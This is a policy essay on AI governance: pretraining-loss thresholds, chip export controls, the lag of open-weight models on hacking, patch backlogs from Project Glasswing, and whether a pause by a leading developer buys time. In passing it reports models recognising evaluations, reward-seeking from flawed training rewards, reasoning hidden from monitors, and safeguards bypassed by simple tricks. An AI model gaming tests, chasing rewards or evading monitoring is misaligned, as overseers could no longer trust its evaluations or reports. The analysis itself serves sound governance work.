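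Another worry is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains on thousands of environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing the task as intended. Kaplan provides some evidence that stronger pretrained models behave better. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest scored 2.67.

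Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Fable 5.2, the largest of the four, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect caution. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

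Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but each used its own text and units, so the figures can't be compared. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the same problem but argues that the figures are still worth publishing because they show each company's progress over time. A regulator could run every base model on the same secret text and compare bits per byte, as Magic did. For closed models, the regulator would need access to the model before post-training, which no developer gives the public.

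Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This preference doesn't obviously serve Anthropic's interests, because a capability limit might well restrict Anthropic first. Its best internal model scored 186.3, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and has no score for OpenAI's strongest internal model.

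Loss seems more useful for deciding when to inspect a model than for deciding whether its developer may build it. A mistake would then result in an unnecessary or late inspection. Inspectors could also examine a model whenever a capability score rose sharply, which would catch a model like o3.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to stop developers in certain countries from getting enough compute, rather than to impose duties on developers that have it. For years Chinese companies could get around American controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

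The rule should matter most for the largest training runs, which few data centres can host. It will be harder to enforce as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model shrinks. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a run that now occupies 3,200 H100s for three months would need only about 360 two years from now. A Chinese developer could rent that many through a foreign intermediary, and the owner of a large data centre might not notice anything unusual about a customer of that size.

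Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). An earlier proposal, the Chip Security Act of 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. Better training methods make a smuggled batch of a few hundred chips more useful, which strengthens the case for tracking. They also make tracking harder, because officials would have to find smaller batches.

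China is still far behind in the size of its data centres. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of energy.

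### How far efficiency makes up for fewer chips

A site with 7 percent of another's capacity has about a fourteenth of its compute. If the leader's effective compute again grows 12-fold a year (threefold from methods and fourfold from chips), a follower with the same methods and a G-fold compute gap is behind by

lag in years = log G / log 12

A 14-fold gap corresponds to about 13 months. The effect of export controls depends on how much they slow the growth of the follower's compute.

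| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Lag now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| 2 times | 13 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| None | 13 months | 20 months | 26 months |

Halving the growth rate adds about three months of lag for each year of controls. Even a complete stop adds less than seven months, because the follower's methods keep improving. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a complete stop would add about four and a half months a year. Export controls can therefore delay a capability's arrival in China, but they can't prevent it while methods continue to improve and spread.

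The table is based on a comparison of two sites, and the gap between them may not match the gap between two developers. A Chinese company can spread its work over several data centres, and an American one may have only part of the largest site. The measured lag of open models, about four months on Epoch AI's index, is much shorter than 13 months, partly because developers that are behind train on the answers of leading models (distillation). If safeguards against distillation keep working, a shortage of chips could cause more delay than it has so far.

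The effect of export controls also depends on whether a data-saving method needs more compute or less. A Chinese developer with a fourteenth of a leader's chips can't run methods that multiply compute 170-fold, so a shortage of text would hurt it more than an American rival that can run them. A method that cut compute fiftyfold, as Magic's did relative to DeepSeek's, would more than make up for having a fourteenth of the chips, but only if the leader didn't have the method too.

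Export controls also limit how many copies of a finished model a developer can run. Learning from less data raises that limit only if the resulting model also needs less computing power to run.

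## Using the time before a capability spreads

Chip controls and compute thresholds can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, so some researchers want governments to focus on using the delay well. After a leading developer finds that its model can do something dangerous, everyone else has some time to prepare before other developers catch up. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Heim and Pilz call it a critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

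### How the plan works

The plan starts with finding the capability early. Leading developers usually have it first, so they and government institutes need to test each new model for it. Heim and Pilz want developers to share worrying results with governments, since officials can't prepare for a capability they don't know about.

Officials then estimate when anyone will be able to download an equally capable model. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had transformed AI hacking, came out in April, which suggests an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warned that open-weight models might not match such a large jump within that time, but a serious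 candidate for doing so, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, appeared in August.

In the meantime, defenders get the new model before attackers do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in important software. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October.

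The last step is to fix whatever can be fixed, including software flaws. Toner also suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical systems, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses.

### Adaptation or non-proliferation

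A non-proliferation policy would try to keep dangerous models from spreading at all, by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards against misuse. Toner accepts that each of these measures might be useful but doubts that they can keep a capability from terrorists indefinitely. Officials can monitor the most advanced models by tracking the largest computing clusters, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and such a model gets cheaper every year.

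Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even real nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling.

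Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controls on development and diffusion block good uses along with bad ones, and become less practical as more developers can build advanced systems. They want society to complement controls by reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion. Combining the two seems right, because the longer controls delay diffusion, the more defenders can do to prepare.

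The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports temporary limits that postpone wide availability, and she finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two. The camps still disagree about whether to aim for permanent control, which would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as the necessary hardware shrank.

### When defence is too slow or too expensive

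A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect people from a pathogen that quickly. Heim and Pilz accept that attackers may have the advantage in biotechnology even if defenders have better models. New antivirals and vaccine factories take years, so a country that started on them only after a dangerous model appeared would finish far too late. Toner thought preparation should already have begun for one biological threat, models that help novices make known pathogens.

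Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways, such as tighter control of access to compute, to delay the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers. The filters and limits on hazardous data discussed earlier would have the same purpose. A delay is useful only if someone uses the time to build defences, and there may be no defence worth building against some attacks.

Toner also admits the time may be too short. If several new kinds of attack became possible within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between major powers, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". This is a serious weakness in the plan, though permanent non-proliferation would be at least as hard to organise that quickly.

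### How soon an open model matched Mythos Preview

Computer security is the best test of lead-time planning so far, because the dates are public. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in which a 32-step attack leads to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

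| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has completed the network | 23 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 and promises the weights by 27 July | 100 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 8 September | Anthropic's public ledger lists 202 flaws as fixed | 154 |
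| 2 November | The ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed | 209 |

Another closed model, GPT-5.5, caught up almost at once, completing the network in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But because GPT-5.5 is closed, OpenAI could still block attackers.

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model reported to have completed the network, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview. It succeeded in one of ten runs in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

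One success in ten isn't clearly worse than three in ten. If the models were equally good and had four successes between them, Kimi would get one or none by chance about 29 percent of the time. But a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. Other results also put Kimi well behind. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did about 20 times.

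Low reliability matters less to an attacker who can try again. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, costs about $46. If Kimi costs about the same, ten runs would cost about $460 and have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The test network had no active defenders, though, and on a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms.

GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning about a free rival, but others also rank GLM-5.3 first among open models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks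 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular.

It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months before August, which means January or February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. Three and a half months after Mythos Preview, an open model could do some of what it did, and after a little over four months an open model could do much of it, but a complete match may have taken longer.

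### How fast maintainers fixed the flaws

Repair has gone more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software and had yet to report 193 more.

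Only about 4 percent of the reported flaws had been marked as fixed, about one a day since April. Maintainers would have had to fix about 39 a day to deal with all of them in the 129 days before GLM-5.3 appeared. Fixes also slowed, with only 15 added to the ledger between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic's total count of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000.

The comparison is partly unfair to the maintainers. The number of findings made public rose from 2,736 to 7,349 in those eight weeks, so many maintainers hadn't had their reports for long. The ledger also omits some repairs. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger never includes flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

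Even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, maintainers would have fixed only about a fifth of the reported flaws, so the software that anyone can inspect has not become safe in the time available.

Finding software flaws is now easier than checking and fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had checked only about 6,000 of them. The company now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers need for repairs.

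The backlog is also less dangerous than its size implies, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced. If so few flaws ever become useful to attackers, which flaws get fixed first matters more than how many get fixed. A developer that gives defenders early access should help them find the worst flaws and send tested repairs, and perhaps pay maintainers for their time, rather than pass on everything its model finds.

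Fixing the code isn't enough either. Developers of open-source software often publish a repair before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to do this with six recent releases of Firefox. A working attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and a victim only had to load a web page. Early access to a strong model can therefore backfire if developers use it to publish repairs faster than companies deliver them to users.

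Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the danger from open models after a wave of critical flaws came to light in October. He took reports that emergency response teams were strained as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. His interpretation is fair for October, but the same teams will soon face stronger models.

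On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had beaten a much better defended network in every completed run. AISI hadn't deliberately left a way in. If an open-weight equivalent followed four to seven months after that date, it would arrive between April and July 2027. It could come sooner, because GPT-6 Astra was already in use in October.

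### How data efficiency changes the plan

Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. With a lead of 129 days, that leaves about 39 days to test the new model, give defenders access, and find and confirm the flaws. If shared training methods improved efficiency enough to shorten the lead by a third, to 86 days, patching alone would take longer than the lead.

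A data-efficient training method lengthens the leading developer's lead if that developer keeps it private. Sharing the method shortens the lead, unless the method takes more compute than followers can afford.

Private gains in data efficiency also have a drawback for defenders. A leader that improves faster discovers dangerous capabilities more often, so defenders may have more time for each one but have to deal with several at once. They would benefit most if the leader used part of its advantage to build defensive tools.

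A sudden jump in efficiency is much more dangerous than steady progress, because forecasts of how long followers will take to catch up assume that they will keep improving at about the same rate. If a small company found a way to train models with a tiny fraction of the usual data and compute, a dangerous capability might first appear outside the leading developers. Nobody would have tested it in advance, and defenders would get no head start.

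A new method could also improve models that people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 placed 15th of 18 models at hacking. When the firm connected Sonnet 5 to software that supplied hacking tools and kept it on task, the model rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen hasn't tested open models with software of this quality but suspects that fully capable combinations of the two already exist. Lawfare notes that security researchers are getting better at using open models to find flaws. Governments should allow for such surprises and start basic repairs before forecasts indicate that they are urgent.

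### Whether a pause by a leader buys time

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic did this to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and it continued smaller-scale research. Whether a pause like this gives defenders more time depends on when it happens and how much trailing developers rely on the leading one.

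Suppose followers would normally get a capability 26 weeks after the leader, and the leader pauses for six weeks before reaching it. Followers that work independently get it on the same date as before, so defenders lose six weeks of early access. Followers that depend on the leader's methods and answers are delayed too.

| Share of the delay passed on to followers | Lead after the pause | When the capability becomes public |
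|---|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks | Same date as before |
| Half | 23 weeks | 3 weeks later |
| All | 26 weeks | 6 weeks later |

A pause before discovery never lengthens the lead in this example, though it can delay the danger. Defenders can use that time for work that doesn't require the new model, such as replacing old software. A pause after discovery is better for preparation because the leader already has the capability, so defenders keep all 26 weeks, and no newer danger emerges while they work.

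In either case, followers would gain only a little ground in six weeks. A leader whose effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year would miss about 1.3-fold growth if it stopped completely for six weeks. That would narrow a 14-fold gap to about 10.5-fold. Anthropic's loss should be smaller, since its research continued.

The benefit is also small if other leading developers don't pause. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's success on AISI's network within weeks, which supports a low estimate. A joint pause by all the leading developers would provide far more time, but that time would help only if somebody paid for repairs during the pause. Spare chips alone wouldn't clear Anthropic's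 backlog of unchecked flaws, because the company is short of people to check them.

### Monitoring open models and sharing incidents

Defenders need to know when a capability has spread, so somebody has to test each strong open model promptly. AISI and CAISI first published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. CAISI took longer with GLM-5.3, publishing its assessment 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own 77 days after the announcement and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

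A test that comes after 77 days can confirm a danger but gives little warning of it. Developers could provide more warning by letting institutes test a model before its weights are published. Z.ai had the opportunity to do this, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 went first to trusted partners, along with a service that scans code for flaws. A Chinese company may not want to give an American or British agency early access, but China could run comparable tests and share the results.

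The tests should also measure what a determined attacker could achieve. AISI says its July results probably understate the open models' capabilities slightly, because it didn't try to get the best performance from them. Booz Allen's experience suggests such underestimates can be large. Testers should give open models the best available software and some fine-tuning, then compare them with closed models on the same tasks.

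Incident reports show which attacks people and AI agents carry out. California and the EU already require developers to report serious incidents, but attacks cross borders and the reports go to different authorities. California's usual deadline of 15 days is more than a tenth of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A shared system could immediately send a short warning with the method of attack and signs that other victims could look for, and the full explanation could follow later.

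Governments would have to handle the details carefully, because a report on an unrepaired flaw is also useful to attackers. They may also fear revealing their own weaknesses to rivals. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is probably the easiest place to start, since it threatens every country. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection that grew out of an unofficial dialogue begun in 2019, American and Chinese experts explore whether their governments could cooperate against such misuse. The leading open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so a warning system that left out either country would miss many important incidents.
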